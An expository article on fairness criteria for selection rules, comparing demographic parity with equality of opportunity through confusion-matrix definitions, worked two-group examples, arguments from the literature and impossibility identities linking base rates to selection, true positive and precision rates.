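# Demographic parity versus equality of opportunity in selection rules: trade-offs and impossibility results

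## Selection rules, base rates and the fairness criteria

A selection rule determines which applicants receive something that the selector will not give to everyone, such as a university place, a job or a loan. Applicants belong to social groups, such as those defined by sex, race or age, and a rule can treat these groups differently even if nobody intends it. Since the 1960s, researchers in educational testing, and later in machine learning, have proposed numerical criteria for judging whether a rule is fair to groups. Two of the best known are demographic parity, which requires a rule to select the same share of every group, and equality of opportunity, which requires it to select the same share of each group's qualified members. These criteria generally conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than another.

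### From features to outcome

In a typical rule, the selector records some features of each applicant, such as income and credit history for a loan, and combines them into a single number, the score. The selector then turns the score into a decision, usually with a threshold rule, which selects everyone whose score reaches some cutoff. The cutoff may be the same for all applicants or specific to each group. The outcome, such as whether a borrower repays the loan or a student passes the course, follows the decision, often years later. A rule can also give a probability of selection instead of a yes or no, as when a school draws lots among applicants who tie at the cutoff. When a computer learns the rule from past cases, researchers usually call it a classifier or a predictor, and some call it a policy.

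In principle, a selector loses nothing by reducing a whole application to one number, provided it is the right number. That number is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of good outcomes among people with features x, where X stands for the features and Y is 1 if the outcome is the one the selector wants and 0 if it is not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, explain that the best way to limit losses from mistakes is to apply a cutoff to this score. The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It is 1/2 if accepting the wrong person is exactly as bad as rejecting the right one. A lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns in interest on a repaid loan, so it sets a higher cutoff. Nobody knows r(x) exactly, because past data never cover every combination of features, so real scores are estimates of it.

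The score may or may not use the applicant's group as a feature. Leaving the group out may have little effect, because the other features often predict it. A visit to a single website is only weakly correlated with a person's sex, but, as Barocas and colleagues point out, the many weak correlations in a browsing history can together predict it fairly accurately.

In this literature, "qualified" means only that an applicant has Y = 1, so whoever chooses the outcome also chooses who counts as qualified. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. By that measure, the default rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, is 18%. The chance of default on an individual new loan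 at the same score is only about 2%. So 82% of borrowers with that score are qualified by the first measure, and about 98% by the second.

A selector seldom learns the outcome for people it turned away. For example, a bank does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Any measure that counts qualified people among the rejected therefore needs an estimate or a substitute outcome that is observable for everyone, such as payments on other accounts.

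### The two-by-two table

Once the decision and the outcome are known, each applicant in a group falls into one of four cells. D is 1 if the rule selected the applicant and 0 otherwise.

| | Selected (D = 1) | Rejected (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Unqualified (Y = 0) | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Let n be the number of applicants in the group, the sum of the four cells. Five quantities follow, each computed within one group at a time:

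- The **base rate** is the share of applicants who are qualified: p = (TP + FN) / n = P(Y = 1).
- The **selection rate** is the share of applicants whom the rule selects: s = (TP + FP) / n = P(D = 1).
- The **true positive rate** is the share of qualified applicants whom the rule selects: T = TP / (TP + FN) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1).
- The **false positive rate** is the share of unqualified applicants whom the rule selects: F = FP / (FP + TN) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0).
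- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified: V = TP / (TP + FP) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1).

The base rate describes the applicants, so the selection rule cannot change it. The other four quantities depend on whom the rule selects. T and V are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as their numerator. T divides it by the number of qualified applicants, so it is the probability that a qualified applicant is selected. V divides it by the number of applicants selected, so it is the probability that a selected applicant is qualified.

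The meaning of "positive" differs between sources. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, where Y = 1 stands for reoffending and people above the cutoff are marked as high risk. A false positive in lending is someone who gets a loan and does not repay it, while in Chouldechova's setting it is someone who is marked as high risk but does not reoffend, and who may face a harsher penalty because of the score.

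### Five criteria

Each criterion below requires some quantity to be equal in groups A and B, or in all groups if there are more than two.

| Criterion | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | s(A) = s(B) | Applicants have the same chance of selection in either group. |
| Equality of opportunity | T(A) = T(B) | Qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in either group. |
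| Equalized odds | T(A) = T(B) and F(A) = F(B) | Qualified applicants have the same chance in either group, and so do unqualified applicants. |
| Predictive parity | V(A) = V(B) | The people selected turn out to be qualified equally often in either group. |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given score v and group g) = v, for every v and g | Among people of any one group with score v, a share v is qualified. |

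Demographic parity is the only one of the five criteria whose formula does not involve the outcome Y. A selector can check it on the day of the decision from a list of who applied, who got in and which group each applicant belongs to. Selectors can check the other four only once outcomes are known, and any doubts about how the outcomes were measured also apply to the results. All five require a record of each applicant's group, which selectors do not always keep.

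Unlike the other criteria, calibration is a property of the score before anyone has chosen a cutoff. The table uses the definition from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Chouldechova's slightly weaker definition requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of Y = 1 in both groups, whatever that probability is. The difference is small, because relabelling each score with its observed probability turns the weaker version into the stronger one. Chouldechova also noted that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, a similar criterion, once someone applies a cutoff, and the worked example further on includes such a case.

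Authors use different names for the same criteria. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity" or "independence". Chouldechova calls equalized odds "error rate balance", and Barocas and colleagues call it "separation". Hardt and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" in their title but mostly write "equal opportunity" in the text.

An example in *Fairness*, a module of Google's machine learning course, shows that a selection rule can meet equality of opportunity without meeting demographic parity. A college has 80 applicants from a majority group, 35 of them qualified, and 20 from a minority group, 15 of them qualified. It admits 14 majority applicants and 6 minority applicants, all of them qualified. The true positive rate is 40% in both groups (14 of 35 and 6 of 15), so the college meets equality of opportunity, even though it rejects most of the qualified applicants. It does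 not meet demographic parity, because it admits 17.5% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants.

In practice no rule meets a criterion exactly, so analysts report the size of the gap as a difference or a ratio. Hilde Weerts's course text *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a hiring model on invented data and finds that it selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The largest difference is 12 percentage points, and the smallest ratio is 0.48. The model does worse on equality of opportunity, with true positive rates of 81%, 74% and 64%, a spread of 17 points. But the test data include only 14 qualified non-binary applicants, of whom the model selects nine, so one different decision would change their rate by seven points. The true positive rate is always based on fewer people than the selection rate, and in a small group that may be very few.

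### Where the two main criteria came from

Demographic parity entered data mining in about 2009. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) studied training data whose recorded labels depend on some attribute without justification, for instance because a biased process produced them. A model that learns from such data reproduces the dependence. They wanted an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal selection rates. This criterion does not use the labels, so it makes sense if one distrusts them.

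In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equality of opportunity, starting from outcomes they were willing to take at face value, such as repayment. Equality of opportunity is the weaker criterion, intended for cases where one outcome is clearly the advantaged one. In lending, it requires that people who will repay have an equal chance of getting a loan, but it doesn't restrict how the rule treats those who will default.

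Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found criteria similar to demographic parity and equality of opportunity in the research on educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Richard Darlington briefly noted the condition that test scores have zero correlation with group membership, a looser form of demographic parity. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Robert Linn described equal precision but did not recommend it. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had considered what is now called equalized odds. Work on such definitions then largely stopped without agreement on which to use.

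### Two groups and five scores

Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and that every applicant has one of five scores. The scores are calibrated within both groups, so 210 of the 300 applicants in group A who score 0.7 are qualified.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: qualified | Group B: applicants | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
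| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 440 |

The base rates are 56% and 44%. A given score means the same thing in both groups, which differ only in how many people have each score.

A perfect selector would take every qualified applicant and nobody else. No cutoff on these scores could achieve this, since even at a score of 0.9 one person in ten is unqualified. The perfect selector would take 560 people from group A and 440 from group B. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so it would meet equality of opportunity. It would also meet equalized odds and predictive parity. But it would miss demographic parity by 12 percentage points, the gap between the base rates. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out perfect selection whenever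 base rates differ.

Now take a selector who has only the scores and applies a common cutoff at 0.5, accepting everyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| | Perfect selector: A | Perfect selector: B | Cutoff at 0.5: A | Cutoff at 0.5: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 560 | 440 | 700 | 500 |
| Qualified people selected | 560 | 440 | 490 | 330 |
| Selection rate (s) | 56% | 44% | 70% | 50% |
| True positive rate (T) | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
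| False positive rate (F) | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 30.4% |
| Precision (V) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 66% |

This rule treats any two applicants with the same score identically, but it violates both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. The selection rates now differ by 20 points, much more than the base rates do. The true positive rates differ by 12.5 points because 110 of the 440 qualified applicants in group B score below the cutoff, compared with 70 of the 560 in group A. Qualified applicants in group B are thus twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A. Unqualified applicants are also selected more often in group A.

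Precision also differs, at 70% for group A and 66% for group B, although the scores are perfectly calibrated. Group B's precision is lower because 40% of the people selected from it have the lowest passing score, 0.5, compared with 29% in group A. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 does not remove the gaps between the groups. It selects 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, which leaves the selection rates 20 points apart and widens the gap in true positive rates to 17 points (69.6% and 52.3%).

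## What each criterion permits, and the case for each

### Objections to demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a rule to select the same share of each group, but doesn't restrict which members it selects. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of what this allows. In the first, a selector deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their later failures seem to justify excluding the group in future. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring, where some firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. In the second, an employer recruits only from finance, not knowing that the most talented students of one group go into engineering while those of the other go into finance. The employer could hire the same share of each group but would get the strongest people from only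 one. In the third, an advertiser shows an offer to equal shares of both groups, but picks people likely to want it in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other.

Hardt and colleagues added that a selector with plenty of past data on one group and little on the other may choose well from the first and almost at random from the second. The selector still satisfies demographic parity if it selects the same proportion of each group.

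Their other objection is that demographic parity forbids perfect selection, as the earlier example illustrates. A selector who could identify all 560 qualified applicants in group A and all 440 in group B, but had to take 500 from each group, would reject 60 qualified people in group A and accept 60 unqualified people in group B. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) sums up the two objections by calling the criterion both too weak and too strong.

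Equality of opportunity is also too weak in some cases. Suppose a rule selects half of the qualified applicants in group A and hardly any unqualified ones, then tosses a coin for every applicant in group B. The true positive rate is 50% in both groups, so the rule passes, even though it ignores qualifications in group B. Qualified applicants in group B are still selected at the same rate as those in group A, which demographic parity does not ensure. The rule fails equalized odds, because it selects half of the unqualified applicants in group B but hardly any in group A.

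Dwork and colleagues preferred a criterion for individuals, which requires a rule to give similar applicants similar chances of selection. The chances of applicants x and y may differ by at most d(x, y), the distance between them for the task at hand. Somebody has to define that distance, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that this is not simple.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of both papers and found the case against demographic parity "rather weak". The objection that the criterion is too weak shows only that meeting it is not enough to make a rule fair. The objection that it is too strong is more serious, but it depends on the assumption that the recorded outcome is worth predicting perfectly.

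### The case for demographic parity

Demographic parity ignores the recorded outcome, so it suits cases where that outcome reflects past prejudice, such as biased managers' evaluations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers it especially relevant where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain and selection is a benefit, giving employment, credit and criminal justice as examples. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls the criterion "non-conservative" because it often forces a change in who gets what. Someone who thinks the existing distribution is unjust will see that as an advantage.

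Dwork and colleagues objected to demographic parity but also made a case for imposing it. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population. Nine-tenths of its members have weak credit, as do one-tenth of the majority, an equal number of people. A bank shows people with weak credit a less attractive loan offer, which seems reasonable. But a bank that wanted to avoid the minority could make that offer insulting. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, while still treating everyone with similar credit alike.

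Another argument from Dwork and colleagues, which is one rationale for affirmative action, is that measured merit misses abilities people could not develop because they lacked resources. On this view, a selector should treat the strongest members of each group as comparable, even if their records differ. Dwork and colleagues also proposed a method that imposes equal selection rates and requires similar treatment of similar people within each group. Across groups, it departs as little as possible from treating similar people similarly, which gives some protection against a selector who deliberately chooses a group's weakest members.

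### The case for equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity allows a rule that selects everyone who is qualified and no one else. Hardt and colleagues argue more generally that the criterion becomes easier to meet as predictions improve, so efforts to improve accuracy also serve fairness. In their credit-score data, equality of opportunity cost the lender much less than demographic parity did.

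Their other argument is that equality of opportunity shifts some of the burden of poor prediction from qualified applicants to the selector. Suppose each group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, but the score is less informative in group B, perhaps because the selector has little data on it. In group A the selector can accept 80 qualified applicants along with 10 unqualified ones. In group B only 40 qualified applicants score high enough to be worth the risk. Without this requirement, the selector rejects the other 60 because it can't predict well enough. If it keeps its rule for group A, equality of opportunity makes it accept 80 qualified applicants in group B too, and lowering the cutoff that far might let in 45 unqualified ones. The selector then bears the loss on them, although in lending, borrowers who default suffer as well. The selector can reduce this loss by gathering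 better information about group B, which the applicants could not have done.

This incentive is limited because the selector could instead raise the cutoff in group A until it accepts only 40 qualified people there too, since the criterion requires only equal rates. The incentive is also weak for small groups, because mistakes about few people have little effect on the selector's overall results. Hardt and colleagues note that equalized odds gives a much stronger incentive, because the selector has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to classify, however small that group is.

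### Wrong and missing outcomes

The value of equality of opportunity depends on how accurately the data record who is qualified. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, distinguish the true outcome Y′ from the recorded outcome Y. In their example, the true outcome is reoffending and the recorded outcome is arrest. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded rates will differ even if the true rates are equal.

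Such errors can let a rule pass the test while it selects good workers at different rates in the two groups. For example, an employer tries out a promotion rule on 1,000 past candidates from each group, using supervisors' ratings to determine who was qualified. In each group, 500 candidates actually do good work. The supervisors rate group A correctly but give poor ratings to 200 of the good workers in group B. The rule selects 80% of the candidates with good ratings in each group. It selects only 60 of the 200 underrated workers, because it learned from similar ratings and gives low scores to people like them.

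| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 500 | 500 |
| Good workers with good ratings | 500 | 300 |
| Selected, among those with good ratings | 400 | 240 |
| True positive rate according to the ratings | 80% | 80% |
| Selected, among all good workers | 400 | 300 |
| Actual true positive rate | 80% | 60% |

The rule passes the test, yet it rejects good workers twice as often in group B as in group A. The errors cause this gap only because the rule is less likely to select underrated workers than correctly rated ones. If it also selected 80% of the underrated workers, it would select 80% of good workers in both groups.

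Suppose the rule also selects 50 of the 500 poor workers in each group. According to the ratings, the false positive rate is then 10% in group A and 16% in group B, because the 60 underrated workers selected from group B count as false positives. An auditor who checked equalized odds would conclude that the rule was too lenient towards group B, when it is too harsh. Checking demographic parity would correctly indicate that the rule disfavours group B, since the selection rates are 45% for group A and 35% for group B. But the auditor could attribute that gap to the recorded base rates, which are 50% and 30%.

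An accurate record can also measure the wrong thing. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, imagine an employer who judges workers by the number of satisfied customers, which is the quality of their work multiplied by their hours. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer has a reason to guess from an application who will take it. Equality of opportunity with this outcome would count people who take leave as less qualified. Jørgensen and colleagues propose changing the outcome to measure hours relative to what one would expect given the leave.

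Selectors seldom learn the outcomes of the applicants they reject, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) points it out in university admissions. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 540 of them repay. The precision is 90%, but the true positive rate depends on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If 100 would have, the rate is 84% (540 of 640), and if 300 would have, it is 64% (540 of 840). The lender can estimate this number from accepted applicants with similar features, but the estimate will be wrong if the rejected applicants differ in ways the data do not show.

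Demographic parity needs no such estimate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to "demographic population representativity", a measure that researchers have applied to cases of selective labels. A selector who adopts demographic parity because outcomes are missing still has to explain why the selection rates should be equal.

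### Two views of the data

One possible explanation is that the groups are really alike. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates what a selector would like to know about people, such as their ability to sell, from what it can observe, such as CVs and test scores. The paper calls these the construct space and the observed space. Since nobody can see the construct space, a selector has to make an assumption about it.

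One assumption, "what you see is what you get", holds that the two spaces are essentially the same, meaning that the distances between people in the data match the true distances to within a small error, such as 0.01. The other, "we're all equal", holds that the groups are alike in the construct space, so any difference between them in the data comes from how it was collected. Yeom and Tschantz apply both assumptions to outcomes, where the first means that Y′ = Y and the second means that Y′ is independent of group.

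On the first view, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing selection rates to be equal is unfair. On the second, equal selection rates undo the distortion. Equality of opportunity relies on the first view for the outcome, since it takes the record of who is qualified as true. In the promotion example the second view is correct, but someone who had only the ratings could not know that.

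Neither assumption covers the case in which the data are distorted and the groups also differ. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, note that demographic parity can then still discriminate in Friedler and colleagues' sense. They also think that "we're all equal" mixes up two claims, one about people's potential at birth and the other about their abilities now. Groups with equal potential may end up with unequal abilities because of differences in schooling or income. For example, women might have worse repayment records than men because lenders give men more time to pay, which would be a measurement error, or because women are more often single parents and really do find it harder to repay.

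Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule that demographic parity is required whenever groups start out equal and either injustice or measurement error has separated them. One might adopt this rule if equal potential is what matters, but they give two counterexamples. In the first, poor families from one group live near polluting factories, which makes a severe congenital disease more common among their children. A treatment before birth cures the disease but causes monthly migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. Demographic parity would require them to treat some healthy children or leave some sick ones untreated, which would harm someone and help nobody, even though the difference between the groups is unjust.

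The second counterexample concerns rescue drones after a flood. Drones save more people in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a system that maximizes rescues gives the mostly urban group perhaps ten times the chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues think the groups' chances should be closer to equal, even if no injustice led people to live where they do. They admit that this example is less robust, since making the chances more equal means saving fewer lives. The first counterexample is convincing, but it depends on healthy people not wanting the treatment. Most unqualified applicants for a job or loan do want it, although some would be better off without it.

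### The same statistics from different causes

Hardt and colleagues proved that a selector who knows only the score, the group and the outcome cannot determine why the groups differ. They constructed two imaginary populations with identical statistics but different causes. In both, half of the applicants belong to group A (g = 1) and half to group B (g = −1). The base rates are 88% and 12%.

In the first population, group membership is directly related to the outcome, with P(Y = 1 | g) = 1/(1 + e^(−2g)). The selector knows each person's group, or can infer it from something like the language spoken at home. It also has a measure X of the person's financial activity, which equals 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people, plus standard normal noise. The best possible score is g + X, so people's scores rise or fall merely because of their group. Using X alone as the score meets equalized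 odds.

In the second population, the groups differ in income W, and income alone determines the chance of repayment: P(Y = 1 | W) = 1/(1 + e^(−2W)). The best score is W, which most people would find less objectionable, but it does not meet equalized odds. To meet it, the selector has to use W − g, which lowers group A's scores and raises group B's.

The statistics match because of how Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income, W. In the first population, the scores g + X within each group form a mixture of two bell curves, centred at g + 1 for qualified people and g − 1 for unqualified people. In the second, W has the same mixture within each group. By Bayes' rule, a person in the first population is qualified with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(g + X))), which is the income formula with g + X in place of W. So the score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both populations.

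An applicant from group A with a score of 1.5 has a 95% chance of being qualified, and one from group B with a score of −0.5 has a 27% chance. In the first population, the two have identical financial activity (X = 0.5) and the whole difference comes from their group, while in the second it comes from their incomes.

Any test that uses only score, group and outcome, including demographic parity, equality of opportunity and calibration, must produce the same result for both populations. Adding the other features does not help if nobody knows what they mean, because W could be the sum of the other two. To tell the populations apart, one needs to know something about causes. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, and they do not treat passing as proof of fairness.

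### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

Philosophers debated equality of opportunity long before it became the name of a statistical criterion. The formal version, or "careers open to talents", requires that positions be open to everyone with the relevant qualifications. Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, give the example of a society where prejudice keeps many women out of higher education. An employer who ignores sex and requires the same degree from everyone still satisfies formal equality of opportunity. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that formal equality tends to reproduce existing injustice in this way.

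Substantive versions of equality of opportunity also consider how people came by their qualifications. John Rawls held that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects, however rich or poor their parents are. Luck egalitarians go further and object to all inequalities that people are not responsible for, including those due to natural talent.

The statistical criterion fits neither the formal nor the substantive version exactly. It can require different cutoffs for different groups, which the formal version would not allow, but it takes qualifications as they stand on the day of the decision, which a substantive version would not do. Recent papers disagree about how to classify it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) counts both demographic parity and equalized odds as expressions of Rawls's principle. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures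 and Trade-Offs*, argues that the criterion called equality of opportunity is not what Rawls meant, and that demographic parity comes closer, because groups should succeed at equal rates if talent is equally common in every group and everyone has had a real chance to develop it. Buijsman also allows for a conditional form of demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect.

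This argument describes a just society, and it doesn't follow that a selector should impose equal rates in an unjust one, where some applicants have missed the training they need. Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, regard demographic parity in hiring as equality of outcome, and say that adjusting a model to achieve it is similar to using quotas. For them, substantive equality of opportunity means giving people the same chance to gain qualifications, for instance by reserving training places for an underrepresented group. That approach addresses the cause of unequal qualifications and still lets the best-qualified applicant be selected, but it does little for people applying now.

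Buijsman accepts that demographic parity makes decisions less accurate and that disadvantaged groups may suffer some of the resulting harm. He would use it mainly for access to positions in society, such as jobs and education, and even there he thinks other remedies may work better. For other goods, he would choose whatever leaves the worst-off group best off. In medical diagnosis he expects missed diseases to do the most harm, which favours equal true positive rates. In lending he worries more about loans that people cannot repay, which neither demographic parity nor equality of opportunity limits.

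## When one rule can satisfy both criteria

A rule can give groups equal selection rates and equal true positive rates even when their base rates differ. But any useful rule of this kind selects unqualified applicants at a higher rate in the group with the lower base rate, and it usually has to select some weaker applicants over stronger ones within one group. Both facts follow from how the rates in the two-by-two table depend on each other.

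### Two identities

Qualified people make up a share p of a group, and the rule selects a share T of them. Unqualified people make up the remaining 1 − p, and the rule selects a share F of them. Adding the two gives the selection rate:

s = pT + (1 − p)F

The second identity comes from counting the people who are both selected and qualified. One can start from the people selected and keep the fraction V who are qualified, or start from the qualified and keep the fraction T who are selected. The result must be the same:

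sV = pT

With the common cutoff at 0.5 in the earlier example, group A has s = 70%, V = 70%, p = 56% and T = 87.5%. The products sV and pT both equal 49%, because 490 of the 1,000 people are qualified and selected.

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, used the second identity to show that selection rates, true positive rates and precision cannot all be equal when base rates differ. If all three were equal, sV would be the same in both groups, so p(A)T would equal p(B)T. That happens only if the base rates are equal or if T is zero, in which case the rule selects no qualified person. Better prediction doesn't help, since even a perfect selector has unequal selection rates when base rates differ.

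Any two of the three can be equal, but the third must then differ by the ratio of the base rates. In the example that ratio is 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27.

| Equal across groups | What must differ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and true positive rate | V(A) / V(B) = p(A) / p(B) | Precision is 1.27 times as high in A |
| True positive rate and precision | s(A) / s(B) = p(A) / p(B) | The selection rate is 1.27 times as high in A |
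| Selection rate and precision | T(A) / T(B) = p(B) / p(A) | The true positive rate is 1.27 times as high in B |

The selector in the first row meets both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. If 78% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, only 61% of those it selects from group B are. Anyone who later compares the two groups' job performance will see this difference.

The other two rows have drawbacks too. The second also requires different false positive rates for the two groups. In the example, group A's rate would be 1.62 times group B's. Garg and colleagues point out that the third becomes impractical when base rates are far apart. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B were qualified, group A's true positive rate could not exceed 25%.

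### Equal selection rates and equal true positive rates

Suppose that s and T are the same in both groups. The first identity gives F = (s − pT) / (1 − p) for each group, and subtracting one from the other gives the gap in false positive rates:

F(B) − F(A) = (p(A) − p(B))(T − s) / ((1 − p(A))(1 − p(B)))

Since s is a weighted average of T and F, T is larger than s whenever the rule selects qualified people more often than unqualified ones. The gap is then positive, so unqualified applicants are more likely to be selected in group B, which has the lower base rate.

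Group A has 120 more qualified applicants than group B, so if both groups have the same true positive rate T, the rule selects 120 × T more qualified people from group A. To select as many people from group B overall, it must select 120 × T more unqualified people from group B than from group A.

This holds even for a selector who knows exactly who is qualified. If the selector accepts 560 people from each group to include every qualified applicant, the false positive rates are 0% in group A and 21.4% in group B.

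The gap disappears in a few easy cases:

- **Equal base rates.** The first factor is zero, so a rule that meets both criteria also has equal false positive rates and equal precision.
- **Selecting everyone.** All the rates are 100%, so T = s.
- **Selecting no one.** All the rates are 0%, so again T = s.

A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance also makes T equal to s, apart from random variation in the draw. When base rates are equal, a rule can meet both criteria but may not, since it can still select well in one group and badly in the other. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example of a rule that meets both. Six women and six men apply for a job, and three of each are qualified. A cutoff score of 5 selects three women and three men, including two qualified people of each sex, even though the qualified women score 7.2 on average and the qualified men only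 4.7.

### What it takes in the example

Suppose the selector has 500 places for each group and can use only the five scores. Selecting the top 500 of each group meets demographic parity. This selects everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9 in group A and everyone who scores 0.5 or more in group B. The true positive rates are 69.6% in group A and 75% in group B.

Group A's rate cannot rise, because the rule already selects its 500 strongest applicants. Group B's rate must therefore fall to 69.6%, or about 306 qualified people selected instead of 330. Replacing an applicant who scores 0.5 with one who scores 0.3 lowers the expected number of qualified people selected by 0.2, so the selector has to make about 118 such replacements.

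| | A: top 500 | B: top 500 | B: after 118 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 390 | 330 | about 306 |
| Selection rate (s) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate (T) | 69.6% | 75% | 69.6% |
| False positive rate (F) | 25% | 30.4% | 34.6% |
| Precision (V) | 78% | 66% | 61.3% |

A plain cutoff for each group cannot produce this result. The possible cutoffs select 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of group A, and 10%, 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of group B. The rates match only at 100%, which selects everyone, and at 50%, where the true positive rates differ.

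Drawing lots among people who tie at the cutoff would allow any selection rate. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves that the most accurate rule under a single constraint per group, such as a fixed selection rate, is a cutoff with lots drawn among ties. But under such a rule, fixing a group's selection rate also fixes its true positive rate. With these scores, the two groups' true positive rates coincide at only one selection rate between 0% and 100%, about 88%, which is too high for most selectors.

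A common cutoff can come close to satisfying both criteria by chance. Garg and colleagues describe two groups of 100 loan applicants with calibrated scores and base rates of 56% and 51%. A common cutoff at 0.49 selects exactly 60 people from each group, with true positive rates of 71% and 69%. Raising the cutoff to 0.55 changes the selection rates to 40% and 20%.

To meet both criteria at 500 places, the selector has to use the scores less well in group B. It could skip 118 of the people who score 0.5, or it could accept everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9 and draw lots for the remaining 200 places among the 500 people who score 0.3 or 0.5. The lottery would select about 80 people who score 0.5 and 120 who score 0.3, giving group B an expected true positive rate of 69.5%, almost the same as group A's.

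Choosing a cutoff at random for each applicant has the same effect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes such rules, whose rates are averages of the rates at each cutoff. Here the selector would use a cutoff of 0.7 for 60% of applicants in group B and 0.3 for the other 40%. People who score 0.3 or 0.5 then have a 40% chance of selection, as in the lottery.

Group B bears most of the harm. About 59 of the 118 people passed over are qualified, compared with about 35 of those who replace them, so the selector also ends up with 24 fewer qualified people. Nobody in group A gains or loses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", which means reaching equality partly by making the better-off group worse off without directly helping the other.

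Requiring equality of opportunity as well as demographic parity hurts group B, the group that demographic parity would usually be meant to help. Qualified people in group B had the lower true positive rate under a common cutoff at 0.5, but they have the higher one under demographic parity alone. Adding equality of opportunity removes that advantage and widens the gap in false positive rates from 5.4 to 9.6 percentage points. A selector in this position needs a strong reason to insist on satisfying both criteria exactly.

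### Adding equal false positive rates

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Under demographic parity and equality of opportunity, the gap in false positive rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or T = s. If T = s, then F also equals s, so qualified applicants are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. Demographic parity and equalized odds therefore hold together only when base rates are equal or selection is unrelated to qualification. Relaxing equalized odds to equality of opportunity allows a rule to satisfy demographic parity and still favor qualified applicants when base rates differ.

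*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's research centre, proves the same result and illustrates it by plotting the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F. For a given selection rate s, the possible pairs of rates for a group with base rate p lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p. Groups with different base rates therefore have lines with different slopes, which cross only at F = T = s, on the diagonal that represents random selection.

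In the paper's example, a bank preselects mortgage applications for closer study. It has 6,000 applicants with long work experience, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. The table compares four rules and lists the experienced group's rate first.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
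| Equalized odds | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Demographic parity and equality of opportunity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |
| Demographic parity and equal false positive rates | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 35% / 35% |

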